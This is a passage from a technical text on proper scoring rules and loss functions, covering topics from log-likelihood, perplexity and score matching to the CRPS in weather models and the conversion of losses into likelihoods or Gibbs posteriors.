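Let q be the density of the true distribution Q. Adding and subtracting log q(Z) splits the risk into two parts:

R(f) = E[−log q(Z)] + E[log(q(Z)/p_f(Z))], with Z drawn from Q.

The first part is the entropy of Q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to the model. It is never negative, because −log is convex and Jensen's inequality therefore gives

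E[−log(p_f(Z)/q(Z))] ≥ −log E[p_f(Z)/q(Z)] ≥ 0.

The last step holds because E[p_f(Z)/q(Z)] is the total of p_f over the region where q is positive, which is at most 1.

The entropy does not depend on f, so the model with the lowest risk has the smallest divergence. On a sample, n times the empirical risk is minus the logarithm of p_f(z₁) × … × p_f(zₙ), the likelihood of n independent outcomes, so minimising the empirical risk is the same as maximising the likelihood.

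If the model class contains Q, then Q attains the lowest risk, which is its entropy. If the class is misspecified, the best model f* is the member closest to Q in KL divergence, called the KL projection of Q onto the class. The excess risk of any other member f is E[log(p_f*(Z)/p_f(Z))], which Grünwald and Mehta call a generalised KL divergence because it compares f with f* instead of with Q.

The closest model can still fit poorly. Suppose half of the outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean −3 and half from one with mean 3, both with variance 1, and the model must be a single Gaussian. The Gaussian NLL is half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant, so the best fit has the true mean, 0, and the true variance, 1 + 9 = 10. The fitted density is highest at zero, where it is 0.126 and the true density is 0.004. At the two true peaks it is 0.080, less than half the true value of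 0.199.

The direction of the divergence matters too. The table compares this broad Gaussian with one that covers only the right-hand peak.

| Model | Divergence from truth to model | Divergence from model to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Maximum likelihood minimises the quantity in the first column. It penalises a model heavily for giving almost no density to outcomes that occur, so the fit spreads out to cover both peaks. The narrow model does better in the second column because everything it generates is plausible, even though it never generates half of the outcomes.

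With conditional models, the closest member also depends on which inputs are common. Buja and colleagues, in their work on models as approximations, call an individual parameter well-specified if its best value stays the same whatever the distribution of the inputs. The single constant that the earlier learner had to predict at inputs A and B is misspecified in this sense, since its best value moved from 0.75 to 0.95 when A became more common.

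### The only smooth local score

The log score depends only on the probability or density that the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. Scores with this property are called local. For three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only smooth proper score that is local.

To prove this, suppose the loss when outcome i occurs is s_i(p_i), where s_i is differentiable. Properness means that, for every Q, the expected loss Σ q_i s_i(p_i) is lowest at p = q among forecasts that sum to 1. Now shift a tiny amount of probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1. At a minimum, this cannot change the expected loss to first order, so

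q₁s₁′(q₁) = q₂s₂′(q₂).

Because a third outcome can absorb the remaining probability, q₁ and q₂ can vary independently as long as their sum stays below 1. Holding q₂ fixed and varying q₁ shows that the left-hand side is a constant, which we can write as −c. The same constant applies to every outcome, so s_i′(p) = −c/p, and integrating gives

s_i(p) = −c log p + k_i.

The constant k_i may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast, so it does not affect which forecast is best. The score is strictly proper when c > 0.

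The argument fails with only two outcomes because q₂ must equal 1 − q₁, which makes every score for a yes-or-no event trivially local. For densities, Waghmare and Ziegel obtain the same result from the representation theorem and credit it to a 1979 paper by Bernardo.

The log score takes little compute because it is local, meaning that it depends on the forecast density only at the observed value. Locality also means that a forecast gets no credit for putting probability near that value. Two forecasters who gave the same density to the observed temperature get the same score, even if one put the rest of the probability within a degree of it and the other put it twenty degrees away.

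### Negative values, units and spikes

For discrete outcomes the NLL is never negative, because probabilities never exceed 1. Densities can exceed 1, so the NLL of a continuous outcome can be negative. For example, a uniform density on the interval from 0 to 0.1 has height 10, so every outcome in the interval has a loss of −log 10 ≈ −2.30. A negative loss is therefore not a sign of a mistake when fitting a density, and the loss can keep improving below zero.

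The NLL also depends on the units. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.07 metres. The expected NLL of the true density is −1.24 in metres and 3.36 in centimetres. Measuring in centimetres spreads the same probability over an interval 100 times as long, so every density falls by a factor of 100 and every loss rises by log 100 = 4.61 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). For a vector with d coordinates, the loss rises by 4.61d. The entropy rises by the same amount and the KL divergence does not change, so models can be compared by NLL if all of them use the same units.

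A more serious problem is that the loss may have no minimum on a sample, as with the regression networks whose variances collapsed. Take the earlier outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15. The best single Gaussian has mean 5 and variance 26, and its average NLL is 3.05. Now take an equal mixture of this Gaussian and a second one with mean 4 and standard deviation σ. The broad component keeps the density at the other four points above a fixed level, so their losses stay bounded, while the density at 4 grows in proportion to 1/σ. The average NLL therefore falls without limit as σ shrinks. It is 0.65 when σ is 10⁻⁶ and −2.11 when σ is 10⁻¹².

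The spike is useless for prediction because new outcomes almost never land on it, and the risk of the collapsed mixture is about log 2 = 0.69 higher than that of the broad Gaussian alone. This does not contradict properness, which concerns averages under Q. The sample is a set of isolated points with no density of its own, and a sufficiently flexible density can concentrate on any of them. Analysts usually set a minimum variance or penalise small variances. Because the data are rounded, they can also replace the density in the loss with the probability of the rounding interval (say, between 3.5 and 4.5), so that the loss cannot fall below zero.

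### Reducing the pull of outliers

The NLL is also unbounded above. An outcome to which the model gives almost no density has a very large loss, so a few corrupted measurements can determine the fit. In the example above, the outcome 15 raises the mean of the fitted Gaussian to 5, although the other four outcomes lie between 1 and 4.

One remedy gives up strict locality and adds a term that depends on the whole forecast but not on the outcome. The proper scores of this form are the separable Bregman scores, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains. Each comes from an entropy of the form ∫ φ(p(x)) dx, with φ concave. Choosing φ(u) = −u^(1+β)/β with β > 0 and applying the representation theorem gives

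S(P, y) = −(1 + 1/β) p(y)^β + ∫ p(x)^(1+β) dx.

The density power divergence corresponds to the score −(1 + 1/β) p(y)^β + ∫ p(x)^(1+β) dx, where p is the predicted density, y is the observed value and β > 0. At β = 1 the score is −2p(y) + ∫ p(x)² dx, which is the Brier score for densities. As β approaches 0, the score plus the constant 1/β approaches −log p(y).

The first term makes the score resistant to outliers. Its slope with respect to a parameter is the slope of the NLL multiplied by (1 + β)p(y)^β, so outcomes with very low density under the model have almost no influence. The integral corrects for this weighting and keeps the score strictly proper.

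Suppose the model is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 2, and β = 0.5. The integral does not depend on the mean μ, so the best μ is a weighted average of the data in which an outcome y has weight exp(−(y − μ)²/16). For the five outcomes, the solution is μ = 2.50. The outcome 15 has a weight of about 0.00006, and replacing it with 150 would not visibly change μ.

This resistance has three drawbacks. When the data really are Gaussian, the estimate of the mean at β = 0.5 needs about 19 per cent more observations than maximum likelihood for the same precision. The loss is also no longer convex in μ, and here it has a second, higher minimum near 15, where an optimiser can stop if it starts in the wrong place. Most importantly, the method treats rare, distant outcomes as errors. If one outcome in five really is 15, the mean really is 5, and an insurer charging premiums of 2.50 would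 go bankrupt.

### Language models and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to a text, which is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). There are far too many possible texts to list their probabilities, so the model predicts one token at a time. By the chain rule of probability,

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_(L−1)),

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

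−log P(x₁, …, x_L) = −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1)).

Each term is the softmax cross-entropy of a classification problem whose classes are the possible next tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303. These sum to 4.382, the loss of the whole text, which equals −log 0.0125.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here the average loss is 1.461, so the perplexity is 4.31. A model that always spread its probability evenly over k tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of k, so this model has the same average loss as if it were choosing among 4.31 equally likely tokens.

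Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens the same way. If another model gives the same text the same probability, 0.0125, but splits it into four tokens, its perplexity is 2.99. That model looks better, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model pretraining as typically maximum likelihood, which minimises the KL divergence to the empirical distribution of human texts. This divergence splits into one term per token, each comparing the true and predicted distributions of the next token, averaged over the beginnings of texts that people wrote. The loss therefore puts almost no constraint on how the model continues a passage unlike any in the training data.

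Cen and colleagues try to improve such continuations by randomly inserting synonyms into the preceding text, both in training and in use. The probability of the next token is then an average over all possible insertions, which takes a lot of computation, so they instead average the log loss over a few sampled insertions. If two equally likely variants give the next token probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the exact loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39, while the average of the two losses is 1.61. By Jensen's inequality the average is never below the exact loss, so the method minimises an upper bound on the NLL. In their tests on synthetic and real text, it improved predictions outside the range of the training data and stayed competitive within it.

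### Densities without a normalising constant

It is often easy to write down a function that is large for plausible outcomes and small for implausible ones, but hard to make it integrate to 1. Let η_θ(x) be the output of a neural network with weights θ, and define

p_θ(x) = exp(η_θ(x))/c_θ, where c_θ = ∫ exp(η_θ(x)) dx.

The NLL is −η_θ(x) + log c_θ. We cannot drop the second term, because the network could then lower its loss without limit by raising η_θ everywhere. Computing log c_θ is infeasible in high dimensions, where even a grid with 100 points along each of ten coordinates has 10²⁰ points.

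Aapo Hyvärinen's solution, from 2005, is to compare slopes. The derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to x is η_θ′(x), because log c_θ does not depend on x. For a one-dimensional outcome, write u(x) for the slope of the model's log-density and t(x) for that of the true log-density, and measure the error of the model by

½E[(u(Z) − t(Z))²] = ½E[u(Z)²] − E[u(Z)t(Z)] + ½E[t(Z)²].

The last term does not depend on the model. The middle term contains the unknown slope t, but t(x)q(x) = q′(x), so we can integrate by parts:

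E[u(Z)t(Z)] = ∫ u(x)q′(x) dx = −∫ u′(x)q(x) dx = −E[u′(Z)].

(This requires u(x)q(x) to vanish at both ends of the line.) What remains is an ordinary expected loss, and the loss is the Hyvärinen score,

S(P, y) = (log p)″(y) + ½((log p)′(y))².

In several dimensions, the second derivative becomes the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, and the square becomes the squared length of the gradient. The score is strictly proper under regularity conditions, because two densities whose logarithms have the same slope everywhere are proportional, and they must be equal since both integrate to 1.

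For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the slope of the log-density is −(y − μ)/v and the second derivative is −1/v. If the true mean and variance are m and s², the expected score is

−1/v + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2v²).

This is lowest at μ = m, where its derivative in v is (v − s²)/v³, which is zero at v = s². The score gives the same mean and variance as the NLL without using the normalising constant √(2πv).

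The log score uses the density only at y, while the Hyvärinen score also uses its behaviour close to y. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, these and all other scores of this kind involve an even number of derivatives, and those with two or more can be computed without the normalising constant.

Slopes contain little information about the relative size of separate peaks. Suppose the true distribution is again the equal mixture with peaks at −3 and 3, and a model puts both peaks in the right place but gives the right-hand one 90 per cent of the probability. The KL divergence is about 0.51, but the Hyvärinen divergence is only 0.013, the same as for shifting the distribution by 0.16. With the peaks at −5 and 5, the Hyvärinen divergence drops below 0.0001, because the model's slopes are noticeably wrong only in the gap between the peaks, where there are almost no data.

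### From slopes to denoising

Matching slopes is the basis of diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. (The technique is called score matching, though "score" there means the slope of the log-density and not a scoring rule.) Let X₀ be a clean data point and X_t = αX₀ + σε a noisy version, where ε is standard normal noise. The density of X_t at x is the average over X₀ of a normal density with mean αX₀ and variance σ². Differentiating its logarithm gives

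slope at x = (αE[X₀ | X_t = x] − x)/σ².

For example, let X₀ be −1 or 1 with equal probability and let α = σ = 1. At x = 0.5, X₀ is 1 with probability 0.731, its conditional mean is 0.462, and the slope of the log density is −0.038.

The only unknown on the right-hand side is a conditional mean, which squared error can estimate. A network can therefore learn the slope by predicting the clean data point from the noisy one. An error in the predicted mean produces an error in the slope α/σ² times as large, so the excess risk of this regression is the Hyvärinen divergence for the noisy density, up to a weight that depends on the noise level. Training doesn't require second derivatives, which would take a lot of computation for a large network, and the noise fills in the gaps between the density's peaks.

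### Models that only produce samples

Other models have no usable density. They take random numbers as input and return a possible outcome, such as a temperature map for tomorrow, and running them again with new random numbers gives another. A loss for such a model has to work with samples.

For a single number, such as a temperature, the standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. Then

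CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x. The Brier score is strictly proper, so the expected CRPS is lowest only if the forecast has the right probability at every threshold. (The distributions must have finite means.)

We can rewrite the CRPS in terms of samples. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast P, and let I, I′ and J be 1 if X, X′ and y respectively are at most x, and 0 otherwise. Then

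E[(I − J)²] − ½E[(I − I′)²] = (F − 2FJ + J) − (F − F²) = (F − J)².

Integrating over x turns each squared difference into a distance, so

CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second lowers the loss for forecasts that are more spread out. Without it, the best forecast would be a single point at the median.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, 1 and 4, and the outcome is 5. The members' average distance to the outcome is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and they are 3 apart. The fair CRPS is the average distance to the outcome minus half the distance between the members, which is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. It is an unbiased estimate of the CRPS of the distribution that produced the members. The plain CRPS treats the two members as the entire forecast, so it also counts the zero distance between each member and itself. This halves the average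 distance between members and gives 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75.

The difference matters in training. Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution and the model can choose only the standard deviation s of its own normal forecast. If the spread term has weight λ, the expected loss is proportional to √(1 + s²) − λs/√2, which is lowest at

s² = λ²/(2 − λ²).

The fair CRPS has λ = 1 and recovers s = 1. The plain CRPS with two members has λ = ½ and gives s² = 1/7, so the model would learn a standard deviation of about 0.38 instead of 1, and its predictions would be far too narrow.

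With two members, the fair CRPS is the distance from the outcome to the interval between them, which is zero if the outcome lies inside it. If one member equals the outcome, the score is therefore zero wherever the other lies. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which presents a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), introduces an "almost fair" CRPS that avoids this degeneracy while removing most of the bias.

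The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and, unlike the NLL, takes distance into account. If the forecast is standard normal and the outcome is 10, the NLL is 50.9 and the CRPS is 9.4. If the outcome is 20, they are 200.9 and 19.4.

For an outcome with several coordinates, Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score,

E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β,

which is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, provided the expected distances are finite. At β = 2 it reduces to the squared distance between y and the mean of the forecast, so it no longer measures anything but the mean. Kernel scores generalise this further by replacing the distance with another function h(x, x′). The divergence of a kernel score is

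d(P, Q) = −½ ∬ h(x, x′)(p(x) − q(x))(p(x′) − q(x′)) dx dx′,

so h must be a function that makes this non-negative for every pair of distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with a symmetric divergence, apart from additions that depend only on the outcome.

### Weather models trained on the CRPS

Weather models trained with squared error predict conditional means, so their maps become blurred at long range, where many weather patterns are possible. Forecasters therefore want an ensemble of distinct forecasts. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running a CRPS-trained ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physics-based system, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025).

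Google DeepMind's weather model FGN is trained with the fair CRPS, using two ensemble members and averaging over all locations and variables. Alet, Price and colleagues compared it with GenCast, the company's earlier diffusion model, in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). FGN had a lower CRPS on 99.9 per cent of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range, and its CRPS was 6.5 per cent lower on average. It was also eight times as fast, despite being larger and producing twice as many time steps, because it runs the network once per step instead of many times.

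The CRPS averaged over locations does not measure whether a forecast gets the relationships between locations right. If two neighbouring towns are always both wet or both dry, with equal probability, a model that independently gives each town a 50 per cent chance of rain has the same average CRPS as the true distribution, but it is wrong about the chance of rain in both. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their loss has this limitation, yet FGN also outperformed GenCast by 8.7 per cent on regional averages. They suggest that the architecture is responsible. All the randomness in an output of 87 million numbers comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole map, so the easiest way to get each location right may be to get their relationships right too. This constraint may be slightly too tight, since some of the maps show faint honeycomb patterns.

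Such models no longer need enormous amounts of computing. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) trained three networks on the fair CRPS in a total of 2.7 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 490 processor-days for FGN. The randomness comes from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. In tests on 2022 weather, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96 per cent of 570 targets, and its average over the main targets was 8.3 per cent lower. FGN's average was another 6.3 per cent lower.

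Part of Sonny-ENS's advantage over the physics-based ensemble may come from better starting data. Sonny-ENS started from a reconstruction of past weather, while the physics-based ensemble started from the analysis that forecasters had at the time. When Cheon also ran Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis, its CRPS rose by 8.8 to 13.9 per cent for forecasts one day ahead but by less than 1.5 per cent beyond ten days, so the advantage is most convincing at longer ranges.

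### Scoring rules inside a diffusion model

GenCast is slow because a diffusion model needs many denoising steps. De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules*, trace this to the squared-error loss. At each step the sampler should use a random clean image that is consistent with the current noisy one, but a network trained with squared error predicts only the average of all such images. This makes no difference in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, but with a few large steps it makes the result blurrier.

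The network takes an extra random input, so it can return different clean images for the same noisy one, and is trained with the energy score. The spread term has a weight λ, as in the calculation above. With β = 2 and λ = 0 the loss is the usual squared error, and with β < 2 and λ = 1 it is strictly proper.

They scored image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones. With few steps, the strictly proper version did better than a standard diffusion model, whose FID was about 3 times as high when the model received a label for the image and about 1.5 times as high when it did not. With many steps, the strictly proper version did worse than the standard model, but values of λ between 0 and 1 still did well. The pattern was similar on robot-manipulation tasks, where λ = 0 worked best with 50 steps and a positive λ worked best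 with 2 or 16.

For λ below 1 the loss is improper and the network's outputs vary too little. De Bortoli and colleagues suspect that this helps because the network only approximates the distribution of clean images, so each random draw adds some error, and these errors accumulate over many steps. A sampler that takes tiny steps needs only the mean, so extra randomness in the network's output can make the samples worse.

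## Turning a loss into a scoring rule or a likelihood

Density estimation scores a whole distribution, but most losses score a number or a label. There are two ways to connect such losses with probability. The first uses the Bayes risk of the loss to construct a proper scoring rule, which works under mild conditions. The second exponentiates the negative loss, which only sometimes gives a likelihood. Some losses, such as the hinge loss, yield a proper scoring rule but not a likelihood.

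### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

Suppose someone has to choose a prediction a and will then lose L(a, y). If they believe that the outcome follows the distribution P, they choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss under P, which we write as a_P. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, score the forecast P by the loss of that prediction:

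S(P, y) = L(a_P, y).

This score, which we have already seen for losses that estimate a mean or a quantile, is proper for any loss. If the outcome follows Q, the expected score of P is the expected loss of a_P under Q. This is at least as high as the expected loss of a_Q, because a_Q is the best prediction under Q. The entropy of the score is therefore the Bayes risk of the original loss.

The construction can make an improper score proper. Under absolute loss, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 does best by reporting 1. The new score gives a forecast of 0.7 the same loss as a report of 1, so it is the thresholded 0–1 loss. The model choice criterion (y − μ)² + σ² becomes (y − μ)², because the best variance to report is zero. Both new scores are proper, but not strictly proper.

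We can also reach the score from the Bayes risk alone. The lowest expected loss H(Q) is concave, just as it is for a proper score, so by the representation theorem each choice of supergradients gives a proper score. For finitely many outcomes, van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, proves that a prediction is optimal for P exactly when its losses, listed outcome by outcome, form a supergradient of H at P. (The proof extends H to weights that need not sum to 1, which makes the other two terms in the theorem's formula cancel.)

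The supergradients of H can exist even when no prediction is optimal. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) gives the example of the smooth, decreasing margin loss φ(m) = 1 − arctan(m − 1)/π. At q = 0.7, its expected loss falls towards 0.8 as the output v grows, but never reaches it. The Bayes risk is H(q) = ½ + min(q, 1 − q), and its supergradients give a score of 0.5 to a forecast on the right side of 0.5 and 1.5 to one on the wrong side. This is the 0–1 loss plus 0.5, so some smooth losses provide no more information about q than the 0–1 loss does.

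### Squared error and the hinge loss

Cranko and colleagues work through the conversion for squared error. The best prediction under Q is its mean m, so the Bayes risk is the variance, E[Y²] − m². A supergradient at Q is h(y) = y² − 2my, and the theorem's formula gives

S(Q, y) = (E[Y²] − m²) + (y² − 2my) − (E[Y²] − 2m²) = (m − y)².

Distributions with equal means always get the same score. For example, a forecaster who is certain that the outcome will be 5 gets the same score as one who gives even chances to 0 and 10, whatever the outcome. The score is therefore strictly proper only for a set of distributions in which no two have the same mean. Distributions for a yes-or-no event form such a set, and for them the score is the Brier score.

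For the hinge loss, recall that an output v between −1 and 1 has an expected loss of 1 − (2q − 1)v. Its lowest value is 2(1 − q), at v = 1, if q > 0.5, and 2q, at v = −1, if q < 0.5. The Bayes risk is therefore

H(q) = 2 min(q, 1 − q).

The hinge loss has Bayes risk 2 min(q, 1 − q). Cranko and colleagues give min(q, 1 − q), without the factor of 2. With the factor, the resulting score is 0 for a forecast on the right side of 0.5 and 2 for one on the wrong side, twice the misclassification score. The factor does not affect properness, but without it the score and the hinge loss would have different Bayes risks.

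At q = 0.5, every output between −1 and 1 has an expected hinge loss of 1. Any of them can supply the score for the forecast 0.5, so we need a rule for breaking ties to determine the score.

### The picture for two outcomes

With two outcomes, we can draw a loss in the plane. Each prediction becomes a point (a, b), where a is its loss if the event happens and b is its loss if it does not. The superprediction set contains these points and every point at least as bad as one of them on both outcomes, so it extends without limit upwards and to the right.

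If the event has probability q, all points on the line qa + (1 − q)b = c have the same expected loss c. For q = 0.7, the line falls 7 units for every 3 it moves to the right. Increasing c from 0 moves the line away from the origin. The value of c at which the line first touches the superprediction set is the Bayes risk, and the point where it touches gives the two penalties of the proper score for the forecast q.

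| Loss | Lower-left boundary of the set | Point touched at q = 0.7 | Bayes risk at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (log score) | the curve e^(−a) + e^(−b) = 1 | (0.357, 1.204) | 0.611 |
| Brier | the curve √a + √b = 1 | (0.09, 0.49) | 0.21 |
| Hinge | the straight edge a + b = 2, from (0, 2) to (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.6 |
| 0–1 | two corners, (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.3 |

The log and Brier boundaries curve smoothly, so lines for different values of q touch them at different points, and we can recover q from the point. The hinge boundary has a corner at (0, 2), and the lines for all q above 0.5 first touch the boundary there, so no formula can recover q from the hinge output.

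Williamson and colleagues turn this into a criterion for any finite number of outcomes. A continuous loss is a composite of a proper score and an invertible link exactly when each point that a prediction can reach is optimal under only one distribution. The proper score is strictly proper if, in addition, each distribution has only one optimal point. The hinge loss fails the first condition at its corners and the second along its edge.

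The superprediction set of the 0–1 loss is not convex, since the points between (0, 1) and (1, 0) are missing. A line moving out from the origin first touches the set at the same corners whether or not we fill this gap, so the Bayes risk depends only on the set's convex hull. A decision maker can also fill the gap by choosing the label at random; a fair coin gives the point (0.5, 0.5). The filled set is the superprediction set of the hinge loss scaled by one half. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that continuous proper scores have convex superprediction sets, and notes that an earlier proof was incomplete.

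### A distribution for each model

So far we have started with a distribution and found a score. To convert a model, we also have to find a distribution for each of its predictions. Cranko and colleagues define a canonical link as a map from a prediction's losses, listed outcome by outcome, to a distribution under which those losses are optimal. In the picture, it maps a point on the boundary to the q of a line that touches the set there.

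This agrees with the canonical link F of a composite classification loss. The derivative of F is the weight function w = −H″. A smooth proper score satisfies S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) = −H′(p), whose derivative is also w, so F(p) equals the difference between the two penalties up to a constant. At the Brier point (0.09, 0.49) the difference is 0.4, and solving 2p − 1 = 0.4 gives p = 0.7. At the log-score point the difference is 0.847, and solving log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.847 also gives p = 0.7. Van Rooyen proves that the loss is convex in such differences for any finite number of outcomes. For the log score, this gives softmax cross-entropy.

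Now take any loss ℓ_f(x, y) for pairs of inputs and labels. For each model f and input x, the losses ℓ_f(x, ·) over all labels are one point in the picture. Let P_{f,x} be the distribution that the canonical link assigns to it. The converted loss is

m_f(x, y) = S(P_{f,x}, y).

Every model now makes a probability forecast for each input. Cranko and colleagues conclude that one can recast any machine learning model as density estimation or conditional density estimation. This is formally true, but the distribution need not be informative. With the hinge loss, for example, the output v = 0.4 is optimal only at q = 0.5, while v = 1 is optimal for every q from 0.5 to 1, so the link's value at v = 1 is an arbitrary choice from that range.

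### What the conversion preserves

The converted loss has the same Bayes risk as the original, a relation that Cranko and colleagues call Bayes equivalence, but the two losses can differ on individual predictions. At v = 0.4 the hinge losses are (0.6, 1.4), while the converted losses are (0, 2), (1, 1) or some other point on the edge, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The converted loss is also as hard to minimise as the 0–1 loss, which removes the reason for using the hinge loss.

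Half the hinge loss, the absolute loss of a probability forecast and the 0–1 loss all have the Bayes risk min(q, 1 − q), so the Bayes risk does not determine a loss. But Williamson and colleagues prove that two proper scores with the same Bayes risk are equal almost everywhere, and everywhere if the Bayes risk is differentiable.

The theory also assumes that each ℓ_f is a bounded function of the outcome. With finitely many outcomes, this excludes little. The log score is infinite only when a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs, and Williamson and Cranko (2023), in *The Geometry and Calculus of Losses*, treat such forecasts as limits of forecasts with positive probabilities. But when outcomes can be any real number, the assumption excludes squared error, so the theorems of Cranko and colleagues cover their squared-error example only if the outcomes have a limited range.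 We can still check directly that the score (m − y)² is proper for distributions with finite variance.

A further condition, input invariance, requires that the same loss functions over labels be available at every input. Straight lines with an intercept satisfy it under squared error, because if a line predicts 3 at one input, the constant line at height 3 gives the same loss function at any other input. Lines through the origin fail, because they can predict only 0 at x = 0. The condition still holds with weight decay on the slope alone, since we can change the intercept to get the same prediction at another input while keeping the slope, and therefore the penalty, the same. The condition fails if weight decay also covers the intercept, because the smallest penalty for predicting 3 depends on the input.

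Cranko and colleagues state that input invariance makes the lowest total risks of the original and converted losses equal, but this also seems to need a richer model class. The classifier f_w(x) = wx, which could not label both x = 1 and x = 10 correctly, satisfies input invariance because every real output is available at both inputs. Its lowest hinge risk is 0.77, at w = −0.1, but its converted risk at w = 2 is twice the error rate, or 0.6, so the two minima differ. They are sure to be equal if the learner can choose its output at each input separately, because both are then the average of the conditional Bayes risks.

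### When an exponentiated loss is a likelihood

The other conversion starts from the fact that the negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of a probability, so a loss ought to become a probability if we exponentiate its negative. Choose a scale η > 0 and consider exp(−ηL(v, y)) as a function of the label y. It is positive, but it is a probability distribution only if it sums to 1. Let

Z(v) = Σ exp(−ηL(v, y)),

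where the sum runs over all labels (or is an integral, if y is continuous). Dividing by Z(v) gives a genuine distribution, whose negative log-likelihood is

ηL(v, y) + log Z(v).

If Z is the same for every v, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising this likelihood. If Z varies with v, the negative log-likelihood contains an extra term and can have a different minimiser. The table gives some values of Z.

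| Output v | Squared error, η = 1, y any real number | Logistic, η = 1 | Logistic, η = 2 | Hinge, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.772 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 1.772 | 1 | 0.607 | 1.135 |
| 2 | 1.772 | 1 | 0.790 | 1.050 |

For squared error, Z is √(π/η) for every prediction v, so the loss corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 1/(2η). Z is also constant in v for any loss that depends only on y − v, provided the integral is finite. Both results require y to range over the whole real line. If the labels are only 0 and 1, Z at η = 1 is 1.368 at v = 0 and 1.558 at v = 0.5, so squared error does not correspond to a likelihood for yes-or-no events, even though it is a strictly proper score for them.

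For logistic loss at η = 1, the two exponentials are the model's probabilities for the two labels, so their sum Z is 1. At other values of η, Z varies with v.

For the hinge loss no scale works. Z is 2e^(−η) at v = 0 and 1 + e^(−2η) at v = 1, and the difference is (1 − e^(−η))², which is positive for every η > 0. We can still normalise the hinge loss, but this changes it. For outputs between −1 and 1 and η = 1, the loss plus log Z is

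log(1 + e^(−2v)) for a positive label,

which is the logistic loss with the output doubled. At q = 0.7, its minimiser is v = 0.424, from which we can recover q, whereas the hinge loss itself has its minimum at v = 1.

One can also choose the scale separately for each prediction. Cranko and colleagues do this in deriving the canonical link for the log score. They divide a list of positive losses by the constant c for which the exponentials of the negated, scaled losses sum to 1. For the hinge losses (0.6, 1.4) at v = 0.4, c is 1.36 and the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36. This method always gives a distribution, but the distribution has no special connection with q because it comes from the log score's link, not the hinge loss's.

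Exponentiated losses are useful even when they are not likelihoods. Suppose a learner sees the forecasts of K experts each day. Vovk showed in the 1990s that if the loss is η-mixable, the learner can keep its total loss at most (log K)/η above the best expert's, however long the sequence. A loss is η-mixable if its superprediction set becomes convex when we replace each point (a, b) by (e^(−ηa), e^(−ηb)). For log loss at η = 1, the boundary becomes a straight line. The Brier score (p − y)² is mixable at η = 2, so with ten experts the learner's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most about 1.15. The hinge loss is not mixable at any η, since its straight edge becomes a curve that bends the wrong way. According to *The Geometry of Mixability* (2023), a strictly proper loss is η-mixable exactly when its superprediction set, scaled by η, slides freely inside that of log loss. Roughly speaking,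 the scaled boundary must be at least as curved as that of log loss everywhere.

### Updating beliefs without a likelihood

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution over models by the likelihood of the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with an exponentiated loss. After outcomes z₁, …, zₙ, beliefs about the model f are proportional to

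π(f) exp(−η(ℓ_f(z₁) + … + ℓ_f(zₙ))),

where π is the prior. This is the generalised posterior, also known as the Gibbs posterior. It has to normalise over models, not over outcomes, so it makes no difference that the hinge loss has a varying Z. The beliefs concern the model with the lowest risk. For example, absolute error gives beliefs about the median without any assumption that the data follow a Laplace distribution. The cost is that there is no distribution for new outcomes.

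They justify the formula by treating the choice of a belief distribution as a decision. A distribution ν over models should put its weight on models that fit the data, but should not move far from the prior without reason. They therefore minimise

η × (the total loss on the data, averaged over ν) + (the KL divergence of ν from π).

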